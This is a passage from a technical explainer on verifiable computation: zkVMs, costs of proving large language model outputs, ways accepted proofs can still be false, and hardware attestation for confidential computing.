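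Translating each program into its own equations requires a special compiler, and loops whose length depends on the data are hard to handle. A *zkVM* instead uses one set of equations that describes a simple processor. An ordinary compiler turns the program into instructions for that processor, and the worker proves that the processor executed them correctly.

TinyRAM, a research system from 2013, was an early design of this kind. Its equations describe a small processor, with one copy for each step of the program. In a later version, the processor reads its instructions from memory, so the same equations work for all programs that run for the same number of steps.

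For each step, the transcript records the instruction, the contents of the registers (the processor's small working memory) and any access to main memory. Equations connect each step to the next. If the instruction is an addition, for example, they require the result register to hold the sum and the processor to move to the following instruction.

Main memory is harder to check because a program may read a value it wrote a billion steps earlier. Copying the whole memory into every step would require far too many equations. Instead, the worker supplies a second list of all memory accesses, sorted by address and then by time. If step 3 writes 8 to address 50 and step 900 reads that address next, the two entries are next to each other in the sorted list, and a simple equation can check that the second value is also 8.

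The checker must also know that both lists contain the same entries. TinyRAM used equations for a network of switches that rearranges one list into the other. Another method encodes the entries of the lists as field elements a₁, …, a_N and b₁, …, b_N, and compares the products

(r − a₁)(r − a₂)…(r − a_N) and (r − b₁)(r − b₂)…(r − b_N)

at a random r. These are polynomials of degree N in r, so if the lists differ, the products agree for at most N values of r.

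A general processor makes programming easier but needs far more equations than a translation made for one program. For TinyRAM the difference was several orders of magnitude, which limited it to very short runs. The worker can divide a longer run into segments and prove each one separately. It can then prove that all those proofs passed the checking program, so the customer receives a single short proof.

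Current systems still use the protocols described above. a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* is part of the documentation for Jolt, a zkVM. Worldcoin's *Sumcheck* explains how the same protocol can verify circuits layer by layer.

A zkVM's proof covers the processor's instructions, not the customer's source code. The customer therefore has to trust the compiler that produced those instructions, as well as the equations and the checking software.

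### What zero knowledge adds

A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the checker learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Alice needs this because a proof that revealed her password would let the checker impersonate her. A hospital could use such a proof to show that it ran an agreed analysis on patients' records without revealing the records to anyone.

The protocols above don't have this property by default. Sum-check reveals partial sums, as *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) points out. When the worker in the example sent 4X + 3, it revealed that g(0, 0) + g(0, 1) = 3, which the checker hadn't requested. The worker can hide these sums by adding random numbers to its messages in a way that keeps the checker's tests valid.

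Correctness doesn't depend on zero knowledge. Thaler treats zero knowledge as an addition to a proof system that is already complete and sound, and notes that the added randomness affects neither property. The biologist supplied the genome data, and the transcript contains nothing that must be kept secret from them, so a proof without zero knowledge would work just as well. Despite the "zk" in its name, a zkVM can also produce proofs without zero knowledge.

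## What do such proofs cost, and can they cover neural networks?

The worker spends time and memory to make a proof, somebody has to send it, and the checker has to test it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, measures all of these costs for a system that proves the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. For a text of 4,096 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU:

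- proving takes 92.5 seconds, 50 times as long as running the model;
- the worker needs about 40 GB of GPU memory and 108 GB of ordinary memory;
- the proof is 141 MB long;
- checking takes 19 seconds on one processor core, without a GPU.

With a text four times as long, proving takes 4.3 times as long but checking only 2.1 times.

A design can keep proofs small by taking longer to produce them. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proofs of about 3.6 kilobytes for each part of a layer, regardless of the model's width, but proving each part takes more than six seconds even for tiny models.

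### Where the worker's time goes

GPUs have special circuits for multiplying short numbers, but a proof needs arithmetic in a finite field. Sable's field has about 2.1 billion elements, so each fits in 32 bits. Random challenges from such a small field would give a cheating prover too high a chance of passing, so Sable draws them from a larger field whose elements each consist of four small ones. Multiplying two of these larger elements takes sixteen ordinary multiplications, and the results must then be reduced modulo the field's prime.

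Commitments add more work. For the 4,096-token text, Sable commits to 117 billion field elements, including 34 billion for the model's weights, which it commits to in advance. It encodes the data to twice its original length and hashes the result.

All these values also have to move through memory. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, tested an earlier system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Proving 64 tokens of GPT-2, a small language model, took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as running the model. Using more than 16 threads didn't help, because the extra threads waited for data. With 256 tokens, peak memory rose from 240 GB to 532 GB. Sanjaya and colleagues then split the proof into linked parts. Proving the parts in parallel was up to 6.8 times faster, while proving them one at a time cut peak memory by up to a factor of eight, so the worker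 has to choose between a faster proof and lower memory use.

A zkVM requires extra computation to prove memory consistency, which means that every value the program reads from a memory location is the last one written to that location. A proof system built for one type of neural network avoids most of this work, because its designers know in advance which operation uses which result.

### Proving Ethereum blocks in real time

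The main benchmark for zkVMs is Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Thousands of computers rerun each block, and they could check one proof instead if it arrived in time.

In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation set targets for such a prover. It should prove 99 percent of blocks within 10 seconds, on hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts. At that power, a 10-second proof uses about 0.03 kilowatt-hours. Each proof should be at most 300 kilobytes and have 128 bits of security, meaning forging one should take about 2^128 attempts.

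By December 2025 the Foundation reported that zkVMs had reached the speed target on suitable hardware. Many of the systems, however, reached their claimed security level only under unproved mathematical assumptions. The Foundation therefore asked for 100 bits of proven security by May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of that year.

### From hours to seconds

Proving a language model's computation looked impractical as recently as 2025. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cited a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. A specialised system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of LLaMA-2-13B (one run through the model), after 986 seconds committing to the weights. *DiFR* repeated an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, plus 23 days for the commitments.

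That estimate was far too high because it assumed a new proof and a new commitment for every token. The worker commits to the weights only once, and one proof made after the reply is finished can cover all its tokens. In Solberg's comparison, zkLLM's 803-second proof covers 2,048 tokens.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a *mixture of experts* model that uses only some of its weights for each token. The FlashProve figures below come mostly from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

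| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion |
| Numerical precision | integer version of a model with 4-bit weights | 8-bit integers in matrix products |
| Hardware | one H100 GPU | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Tokens proved together | 24 requests of 1,024 | one text of 4,096 |
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
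| Proof size | 18.8 MB per request | 141 MB |
| Checking time, one thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Proving time ÷ running time | 72 to 94 | 50 |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The two ratios use different baselines. Solberg divides by the running time of Sable's own integer software. Sable's ratio is about 90 when compared with a faster server that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers. Proving a language model's output therefore takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as serving it efficiently. In 2025, Verde's designers put the figure at about 10,000.

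FlashProve's speed depends on proving many requests together. With one request at a time, it falls to 17 tokens per second (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

Solberg also notes that the systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks most likely to follow the given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Sable proves every generated token, including any random choice among likely tokens and the decision to stop. It doesn't hide the weights, so it suits models whose weights are public. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, says that hiding the weights adds about 3 percent to the proving time with a method developed by the proof company Succinct.

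Using fewer weights per token doesn't reduce proving time proportionally. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, yet Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens. Attention still takes as much work, and the proof has to cover the commitment to all the weights.

### Replacing rounded numbers with integers

Both systems replace the model's floating-point numbers with integers, a form of *quantization*. With a scale of 1/64, for example, the weight 0.37 becomes 24, because 24/64, or 0.375, is the nearest multiple of 1/64. With a scale of 1/32, the input 2.5 becomes 80. The product of the integers is 1,920, which stands for 1,920/2,048, or 0.9375, compared with the exact answer of 0.925.

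Integer arithmetic in a field can give wrong results because values wrap around. In the field of 101 elements, 10 × 12 = 19, so a worker could pass off 19 as the product. Sable prevents this with limits that keep both sides of every equation below the prime. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 2^29, which is below Sable's prime of nearly 2^31.

Matrix products are sums of products, so sum-check handles them well. The exponential function in softmax isn't a polynomial, so the worker looks up its rounded value in a public table and proves that every pair of input and output it used is in the table. If a₁, …, a_N are the pairs it used, each encoded as a field element, t₁, t₂, … are the rows of the table, and m_j is the number of times it used row j, the checker tests at a random r whether

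1/(r − a₁) + … + 1/(r − a_N) = m₁/(r − t₁) + m₂/(r − t₂) + …

If the worker uses a pair that isn't in the table, the left side has a term that nothing on the right can cancel, so the two sides almost certainly differ.

This test fails if the worker uses the same false pair p times in a field with p elements. The p equal terms add up to p/(r − a), which is zero because p equals zero in this field. This could happen in Sable, which makes 720 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens in a field of 2.1 billion elements. Sable therefore divides the lookups into 726 groups, each smaller than p, and gives each group its own counts.

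Non-linear steps can take longer to prove than the matrix products that take up most of an ordinary run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, reports that softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time for four models with more than a billion parameters each. Softmax works on a score for each pair of tokens, so its share grows with the length of the text.

### Is the integer model the one people use?

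A proof about the integer model doesn't show what the original floating-point model would have output. Solberg compared the two on a set of Wikipedia articles, and they agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions. A common 8-bit floating-point version agreed with the original at 95.5 percent. The integer model seems to be about as capable as the original, scoring 81.8 percent against 83.2 on tests of general knowledge and 88.0 against 88.6 on school mathematics. But its answers will often be worded differently, since one changed token can affect everything after it.

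The provider can solve this problem by serving the integer model to its customers, as Sable's design assumes, but it would then have to give up its faster floating-point software. If it keeps that software, an honest reply may differ from the integer model's, and the provider can't prove that such a reply is honest. The floating-point model may also give different outputs for the same input. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input, with no random choice of tokens, gave 80 different outputs.

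*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the floating-point software unchanged. The server records intermediate results while it runs and commits to them. The prover then shows that randomly sampled blocks of the computation are correct to within the rounding error expected of a single operation. Each check starts from the server's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors from earlier blocks don't affect it. In tests on five models, the tolerances caused no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic.

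With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10 percent would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work to prove each reply. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

### Proofs with rounded numbers

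Another possibility is to let the proof itself use rounded numbers. Das and colleagues took this approach in their November 2026 extension of the GKR protocol, which uses two error thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger one, Δ. If C(x) is the exact output of the circuit and y is the worker's answer, then:

- if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀ and the worker is honest, the checker always accepts;
- if |y − C(x)| > Δ, the checker rejects with high probability, whatever the worker does.

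For an error between the thresholds, it may do either.

Simply adding a tolerance to each step of GKR would be unsafe. A worker could make an error just below the tolerance in every layer, and these could add up to a large error in the output. A large error could also shrink over several steps, because a polynomial can be small at many points without being zero there. For example, X − 1 is smaller than 0.01 at about 0.3 percent of the complex numbers of absolute value 1. A challenge at one of these points shrinks an error a hundredfold, and a few more such challenges could bring it below the tolerance.

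Das and colleagues therefore set the tolerances starting from the input and working up to the output. At the input, the checker computes the final value itself, so it can bound its own rounding error. Suppose that, except with small probability, each layer shrinks an error by at most a factor of 1,000. If the checker can detect an error of 10^−9 in the input, it can detect one of 10^−6 in the layer above, 10^−3 in the next and 1 in the output.

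The protocol also has to keep numbers from growing too large. A complex number with absolute value 1 keeps that absolute value when raised to any power, so the protocol draws all its challenges from such numbers. GKR usually merges two claims using a random point on a line, but this would produce numbers with other absolute values. Das and colleagues instead add the claims together with a random weight.

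These proofs need more precision as circuits get deeper. In the example above, each layer takes three decimal digits, so a circuit with 100 layers would need about 300, whereas the 64-bit floating-point format has about sixteen. A sharper analysis might lower this requirement. The worker's number of operations grows only slightly faster than the size of the circuit, but this is a theorem about growth, not a measured running time. The circuits also contain only additions and multiplications, so a language model's softmax would need a polynomial approximation.

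### When is a proof cheaper than a second run?

Let P be the cost of making a proof, V the cost of receiving and checking it, and R the cost of rerunning the job on a machine the checker trusts. If n people want to check the same result, a proof is cheaper when P + nV < nR, or

n > P/(R − V).

If V is at least as large as R, a proof never pays, however many people check it.

Solberg prices a GPU at $2.50 an hour, so a proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and repeating the run costs about 0.13 cents. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour, checking the proof costs about 0.02 cents, and the proof becomes cheaper than having every checker repeat the run once there are about 60 checkers. But each checker also has to download the proof. Even at 1 cent per gigabyte, downloading 141 MB costs 0.14 cents, which is more than repeating the run. With the same other costs, a 19 MB proof would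 become cheaper at about 70 checkers.

For a single customer, a proof is worth its cost only if a trusted second run would cost at least 50 times as much as the first. Even if the biologist's genome program were as easy to prove as a language model, proving the $2,800 run would cost about $140,000, so renting a second cluster from another company would be far cheaper. A proof can be worthwhile for Ethereum because its thousands of computers can share it.

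When the weights or the data are secret, the customer can't rerun the job, so the alternatives to a proof are hardware attestation and statistical audits that take less computation. The provider can also commit to every reply and prove only a random 1 percent, as Song suggests. If a proof takes about 100 times as long as the reply, this requires about as much computation as running everything twice, but like any small spot check, it will probably miss a single faked reply.

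## How can an accepted proof still be false?

The soundness theorem makes it very unlikely that a worker will pass the check when a particular set of equations has no solution. It assumes that the equations describe the program correctly, that the worker can't predict the challenges and, for most SNARKs, that certain mathematical problems are hard. An accepted proof can be false if any of these assumptions fails, and each has failed at least once.

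### Missing equations

When a programmer translates a program into equations, the equations must allow only the correct result. For example, a test that sets y to 1 if a and b differ, and to 0 otherwise, needs both y = m(a − b) and (1 − y)(a − b) = 0, where the worker supplies m. Suppose the programmer forgets the second equation. With a = 5 and b = 3, y should be 1, but a dishonest worker can choose m = 0, which makes y = 0 and falsely indicates that 5 equals 3. Random challenges will not detect this, because the remaining equation holds.

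A circuit with this fault is *under-constrained*. Ordinary tests rarely find the fault because an honest worker computes the right values and its proofs pass. To find it, a tester has to look for a second solution with the same input but a different output. An unnecessary equation instead makes some honest runs impossible to prove, which users tend to notice quickly.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, found that developers struggle to write circuits without such mistakes. It attributed this partly to the programming tools, most of which are so low-level that people without expert knowledge of cryptography can easily misuse them.

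In a zkVM, where all programs share one set of equations, a missing equation affects every program that uses the faulty instruction. In June 2025 RISC Zero, which develops a zkVM, disclosed that three releases had lacked an equation for instructions that read two registers and write to a third. A dishonest worker could make the processor treat the two inputs as the same value and still produce a valid proof, for example that 20 divided by 5 is 1. RISC Zero fixed the circuit and told its users to upgrade.

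A customer could demand proofs from two separately written zkVMs. This would catch many such mistakes, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that two teams may well forget the same equation.

### When the worker can predict the challenges

The Fiat–Shamir transform is safe only if its hashes cover everything the worker could otherwise change. Suppose a worker wants to prove that four values add up to 11, using the sum-check protocol in the field of 101 elements. It sends the lines 5X + 3 and 18Y + 5, and hashing them gives the challenges 5 and 7. The proof now passes if the extension of the four values equals 30 at the point (5, 7). If the hash covers only the two lines, the worker can still choose the values after seeing the challenges. It can pick 73, 3, 1 and 6, whose extension is 30 at that point, although they add up to 83.

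In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits reported omissions of this kind in several implementations of well-known proof systems, and called the flaw Frozen Heart.

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a verifier can accept a proof of a false statement even when the hash covers everything it should. Earlier examples involved protocols designed to fail, but this attack works on a standard GKR-based argument, whatever hash function it uses.

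The attack needs a program that computes the same hash as the checker. GKR starts by comparing the extensions of the claimed output and the real output at a random point r. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, r is a hash that depends on the worker's commitment to the input. The program receives the input, and the worker can supply any other data that goes into the hash, so the program can compute r.

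In a simplified version, the program computes r and then outputs the two values r and r − 1. The extension of two values u and v is u(1 − r) + vr at the point r, which in this case gives

r(1 − r) + (r − 1)r = 0.

The worker claims that the output is (0, 0), whose extension is also zero at r. The claim is false, because r and r − 1 can't both be zero. But the protocol tests the output only by comparing extensions at r, and the worker can prove everything after that honestly.

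The interactive version isn't affected because the checker draws r at random after the worker has committed to the input, and no program can compute r in advance. The biologist is the only person who needs convincing about the genome analysis, so they could avoid the problem by sending random challenges from the laptop.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also showed how to rewrite any circuit so that it still gives the same output on every input, but a worker can produce an accepted proof for any output. Testing the program therefore can't reveal the change. The risk is small for the biologist running a program they wrote themselves, but greater for a service that accepts programs from strangers.

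The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the result exciting in theory but didn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the programs it needs are still highly contrived. That seems right for programs that have no reason to compute the checker's hash. One defence is to choose a hash too complex for the permitted circuits to compute. This defence is hard to use in a zkVM, which is meant to run any program, and it rules out programs that check other proofs, since these have to compute the hash.

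### The proximity-gap conjectures

Many SNARKs use no cryptography except hashes. In these systems, the worker commits to a long table that is supposed to list the values of a low-degree polynomial, and the checker reads a few random entries to test this. The tables that always pass the test are the codewords of a *Reed–Solomon code*. If the polynomial has k coefficients and the table has n entries, the code's rate is ρ = k/n. At a rate of 1/4, the table is four times as long as the original data.

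There are usually many tables to test, so the checker saves time by testing a random combination of them, such as f + zg for two tables f and g and a random number z. This is safe only if a bad table can't be hidden in a combination that looks good. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the property that prevents this, called a *proximity gap*. If enough of the combinations are close to codewords, then f and g are too.

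"Close" means differing from a codeword in at most a fraction δ of the entries. The larger the δ for which the gap holds, the fewer entries the checker has to read, because a random entry misses a table that is wrong in a fraction δ of its places with probability 1 − δ. As Goyal and Guruswami (2025), in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, explain, researchers had proved the gap for δ up to 1 − √ρ, a value known as the Johnson radius. Many designers assumed that it held almost up to 1 − ρ, known as capacity. At a rate of 1/4, this assumption halves the number of entries to read:

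| Largest δ | Status before November 2025 | Chance that one entry misses | Entries for 100 bits of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Johnson radius) | proved | 1/2 | 100 |
| 3/4 (capacity) | conjectured | 1/4 | 50 |

In November 2025, Crites and Stewart disproved the capacity conjectures behind four widely used protocols (FRI, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR) in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*. Two other groups refuted similar conjectures at about the same time. Crites and Stewart proposed slightly weaker replacements, which remain unproven. Under these, the limit on δ is only about 3 percent lower for fields with at least 2^31 elements, so proofs would need to grow only a little.

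The refutation of the conjecture doesn't by itself let anyone forge a proof, although Mohnblatt (2025) reports in *Proximity Gaps* that many commentators were quick to call it a huge blow for SNARKs. It does lower the security level that a designer can honestly claim. At a rate of 1/4, a system that reads 64 entries has 128 bits of security under the old conjecture but only 64 proven bits. The Ethereum Foundation demanded proven security a month after the refutation.

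Mathematicians have since shown that some related codes have the property designers had hoped for. Goyal and Guruswami proved optimal proximity gaps for several families, including Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen evaluation points. In January 2026, *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* did the same for codes that bundle several neighbouring values into one symbol. Most working systems instead evaluate their polynomials at regularly spaced points of the field, which makes encoding fast. As of June 2026, nobody knew exactly where between the Johnson radius and capacity the gap fails for the resulting codes. The Ethereum Foundation has offered $1 million for an answer.

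### Trusted setups and quantum computers

Large projects usually have many people generate the secret number for a trusted setup together, so that forging a proof would require all of them to have kept their shares. The procedure can still be flawed. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, discovered that its setup had produced extra values that should never have been public. Anyone who understood the flaw could have used them to forge proofs and create counterfeit coins. The company switched to a different proof system that October and revealed the flaw in February 2019. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

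Many of the polynomial commitments that a quantum computer could break use an *elliptic curve*, a set of points with a kind of addition. Chen's *Securing the future* lists elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, among today's most widely used public-key methods. The danger to proofs is less urgent than the danger to secrets. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them in ten years, but a future forger can't deceive a checker who accepted a proof ten years earlier. The old proof would not, however, convince someone who first saw it after such a computer existed.

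### AI attacks on cryptography

An AI-discovered attack may weaken these curves much sooner. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the weak schemes, but they said they would move their own systems to the post-quantum standards, which are based on different mathematics, by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes a list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency says operators should look for in their systems. The list includes most elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, as well as pairing-based cryptography. A *pairing* is an operation on special elliptic curves that lets a checker test products of hidden numbers, and many of the shortest SNARKs depend on it.

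Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, infers that someone has broken or seriously weakened 256-bit elliptic curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and long RSA keys, so the list might look the same without any new attack, though this explains the hurry less well. Valsorda notes that the agency now accepts a key exchange that combines old and new methods, against all its previous recommendations, because it is the most widely available. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

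On December 6, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash, and urged people to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Tornado Cash lets users withdraw a deposit by proving that they made one, without revealing which. The proof is a SNARK that relies on pairings over a curve called BN254. Anyone who could forge such a proof could withdraw other people's money.

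The foundation said that the Ethereum blockchain itself and ordinary wallets were safe. However, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026), Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, thinks that nation-states may be able to attack BLS12-381. The network uses this larger pairing curve for the signatures of the machines that approve blocks.

None of these weaknesses has been publicly reported in a standard hash function. The attacks that Anthropic published in July were on HAWK and a shortened version of the cipher AES, neither of which is a hash function. Proofs that rely only on hashes therefore look safer for now than those that use pairings, though they are much longer. Many zkVMs finish by compressing a long hash-based proof into a short pairing-based one, so a forger would only have to forge the short one.

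In another AI result, from October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that 3-SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem, takes exponential time to solve. One can write the search for two inputs with the same hash as a 3-SAT formula, but for a function such as SHA-256 the formula has tens of thousands of variables. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables is faster than exponential, yet for n = 30,000 it would need about 2^2000 steps, while trying inputs until two hashes match takes about 2^128. The refutation therefore doesn't break the hashes or the curves, although a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT might.

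### Machine-checked soundness

Software can check every step of a soundness proof, and in 2026 several projects did this for the protocols that SNARKs use. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, studies a system that proves changes to a Merkle tree, such as a new balance in a list of accounts. AI systems wrote the code and drafted the proofs under Kim's direction. The security argument has three parts:

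- the protocol rarely accepts a false claim about the circuit;
- the circuit accepts exactly the valid changes;
- the root of the tree determines what the tree contains.

For the first part, Kim proves that the chance of accepting a false claim is at most (s + Σ(8sᵢ + 1))/|F|, where the circuit has 2^s outputs and layer i reads 2^(sᵢ) values. The challenges come from the field F, which has almost 2^124 elements. With 2^20 outputs and 100 layers that each read 2^20 values, the chance is below one in 2^109. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, has verified the core of this argument, but a few steps that connect it to the actual checker exist only on paper.

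The second part shows why a theorem's exact wording matters. Isabelle confirmed that if the checker's software encodes the worker's data, the circuit accepts exactly the valid changes. The circuit includes equations that pass the hash from each level of the tree to the next. Kim points out that the theorem would remain true without these equations, because correctly encoded data satisfy them anyway. But a dishonest worker that encoded its own data could then prove an invalid change. Kim therefore proves, on paper, a stronger theorem that covers any input the worker might send and would be false without the equations.

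The theorem also has to be about the path that the worker actually sent. Proving that some valid path through the tree exists is not enough. There are far more possible paths than roots, so almost every root probably has a valid path for almost any entry, even if nobody could find it.

Kim's results assume that the parts of the circuit that compute hashes are correct. They cover the interactive protocol with truly random challenges, so they don't rule out the attacks on Fiat–Shamir. For the third part, Kim has to assume that nobody can find valid paths for two different entries at the same place in the tree. This is a substantive assumption, because collisions are easy to find in the hash function that combines the tree's branches.

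Other projects use Lean to cover different parts of the problem. Kim reports that complexitylib contains proofs that GKR is complete and sound for circuits of additions and multiplications. The library for the GordieHowe proof system does more to prevent missing equations, because Lean checks that each compiled circuit in its applications enforces the intended conditions. The project for another system, Longfellow, models the non-interactive checker but takes the circuit as given, so its theorem would still hold for a circuit with a missing equation.

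## Can hardware vouch for the program it runs?

A worker can offer a signature from the chip that ran the program instead of a mathematical proof. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip meant to shield a program from the machine's owner. The chip keeps other software out of this area, encrypts the program's data in memory, and signs an attestation of which program it has loaded. Running a language model this way takes a few percent longer, while current proof systems take at least 50 times as long as the run itself. The protected area is also meant to stop the cloud provider's staff from reading the biologist's genomes, which a proof of the output can't do.

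### How attestation works

Suppose the biologist wants to send the genomes only to a machine that has loaded the agreed program.

1. In the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. It also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips.
2. When the provider loads the program, the chip hashes the program's starting contents. This hash is called the *measurement*, and changing a single instruction changes it.
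3. The biologist's laptop sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurement and the version numbers of its own firmware.
4. The laptop checks the signature on the report and the manufacturer's signature on the certificate. It then compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expected, and rejects firmware with known flaws.
5. The laptop now has evidence that some genuine chip has loaded the program, but the program may not be at the other end of the connection. The program therefore creates a new pair of keys, and the chip puts a hash of the public one in its report. The laptop encrypts the genomes so that only the holder of the private key can read them.

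The comparison in step 4 works only if the biologist knows which measurement to expect. In practice, someone the biologist trusts has to compile the published source code and get exactly the same file as the provider.

### What an attestation shows

Attestation mainly supports the claim that a particular program produced the answer. But the chip measures the program only when the program is loaded. If an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the running program, the measurement stays the same.

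The output claim needs further assumptions. The program can sign its answer with the key from step 5, but the answer is right only if the program is correct and the chip runs it correctly. A processor that silently corrupts data can pass attestation and return a wrong answer.

For the place-and-time claim, the random number shows that the chip signed the report after the biologist asked for it. The certificate identifies the chip, but not the building it is in. An attestation doesn't support the exclusivity claim, since the server may also be running other customers' programs. The biologist may not mind, as long as those programs can't read the genomes.

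Hardware attestation requires trusting many more components than a proof does. In TDX, one of Intel's trusted execution environments, these include the processor, the firmware that manages protected programs, and the loaders that start this firmware, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). A program protected by SGX, an older Intel technology, signs the final report, so anyone who can steal keys from SGX can also forge TDX reports.

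The customer must also trust the factory, the manufacturer's handling of its keys, and the signature scheme. Intel's TDX reports use signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that Valsorda suspects someone has broken or seriously weakened. AMD's equivalent reports use the larger P-384. Soundness theorems bound the probability that a proof of a false claim will pass, but no such theorem exists for attestations.

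### Processors and AI accelerators

SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so customers can move existing software into it with few changes. Both are meant to protect the virtual machine even from the *hypervisor*, the provider's software that runs virtual machines on a server. The industry calls this kind of protection *confidential computing*.

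The GPUs that run AI models also need protection. Like the processors, Nvidia's H100 has a secret key and a certificate. A protected virtual machine on the main processor checks the GPU's attestation, and the two encrypt everything they send each other. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, because that memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU chip, where the wires are hard to reach.

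The GPU computes at almost its normal speed in this mode, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data entering and leaving it. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured an overhead below 7 percent for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for large models and long texts. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), the H100 produced 4 to 8 percent fewer tokens per second. Models on Intel processors lost less than 10 percent of their speed, and the delay before each token grew by less than 20 percent.

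### Guarding a large memory with a small one

A server keeps most of a program's data on separate memory modules, and anyone who opens the case can reach the wires that lead to them. Encryption hides the data on these wires, and a checksum made with a secret key can reveal whether somebody has altered it. But neither guarantees *freshness*, which means that data read from memory is the latest version written. Suppose a program stores a bank balance of 100 and later changes it to 40. If an attacker puts back the old encrypted 100 with its old checksum, the processor accepts them because both are genuine.

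*Checking the Correctness of Memories* (Manuel Blum, Will Evans and colleagues, 1991) describes how a checker with a small trusted store can use a large memory that an adversary controls. The checker builds a Merkle tree over the memory and keeps only its root in the trusted store.

The checker tests every block it reads against this root. To write a block, it first checks the old contents the same way, then computes the new hashes and replaces the root. When the balance changes from 100 to 40, the root changes too, so the old 100 no longer matches it.

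A billion blocks (2^30) need a tree with 30 levels, so every read fetches 30 extra hashes. Processors usually move data in 64-byte blocks. With 32-byte hashes, each read would require another 960 bytes, and the tree would take up as much memory as the data. If each hash covers eight items instead of two, the tree has only ten levels. The chip can also keep the top of the tree in its own storage. In a two-way tree, keeping the 2^20 hashes 20 levels below the root takes 32 MB and leaves only ten levels to check.

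Elette Boyle, Ilan Komargodski and Neekon Vafa proved in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* (2024) that no design can avoid this growth altogether. Suppose the memory has n blocks and the trusted store is much smaller, at most n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above zero. A checker that verifies every access must then touch the memory at least on the order of log n / log log n times for each read or write. For a billion blocks, this expression is about 6, but the bound also includes a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. The best known designs match the bound up to a constant. If a design makes very few touches per read, the number per write grows as a power of n.

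A checker can avoid this bound by waiting until the end to test whether all the reads were correct. Blum and colleagues also described this kind of checker, called an *offline* checker. It stores each value with the time it was written and keeps two running fingerprints, one of everything it has written and one of everything it has read. After each read, it writes the value back with a new time. At the end, it reads the whole memory and compares the fingerprints.

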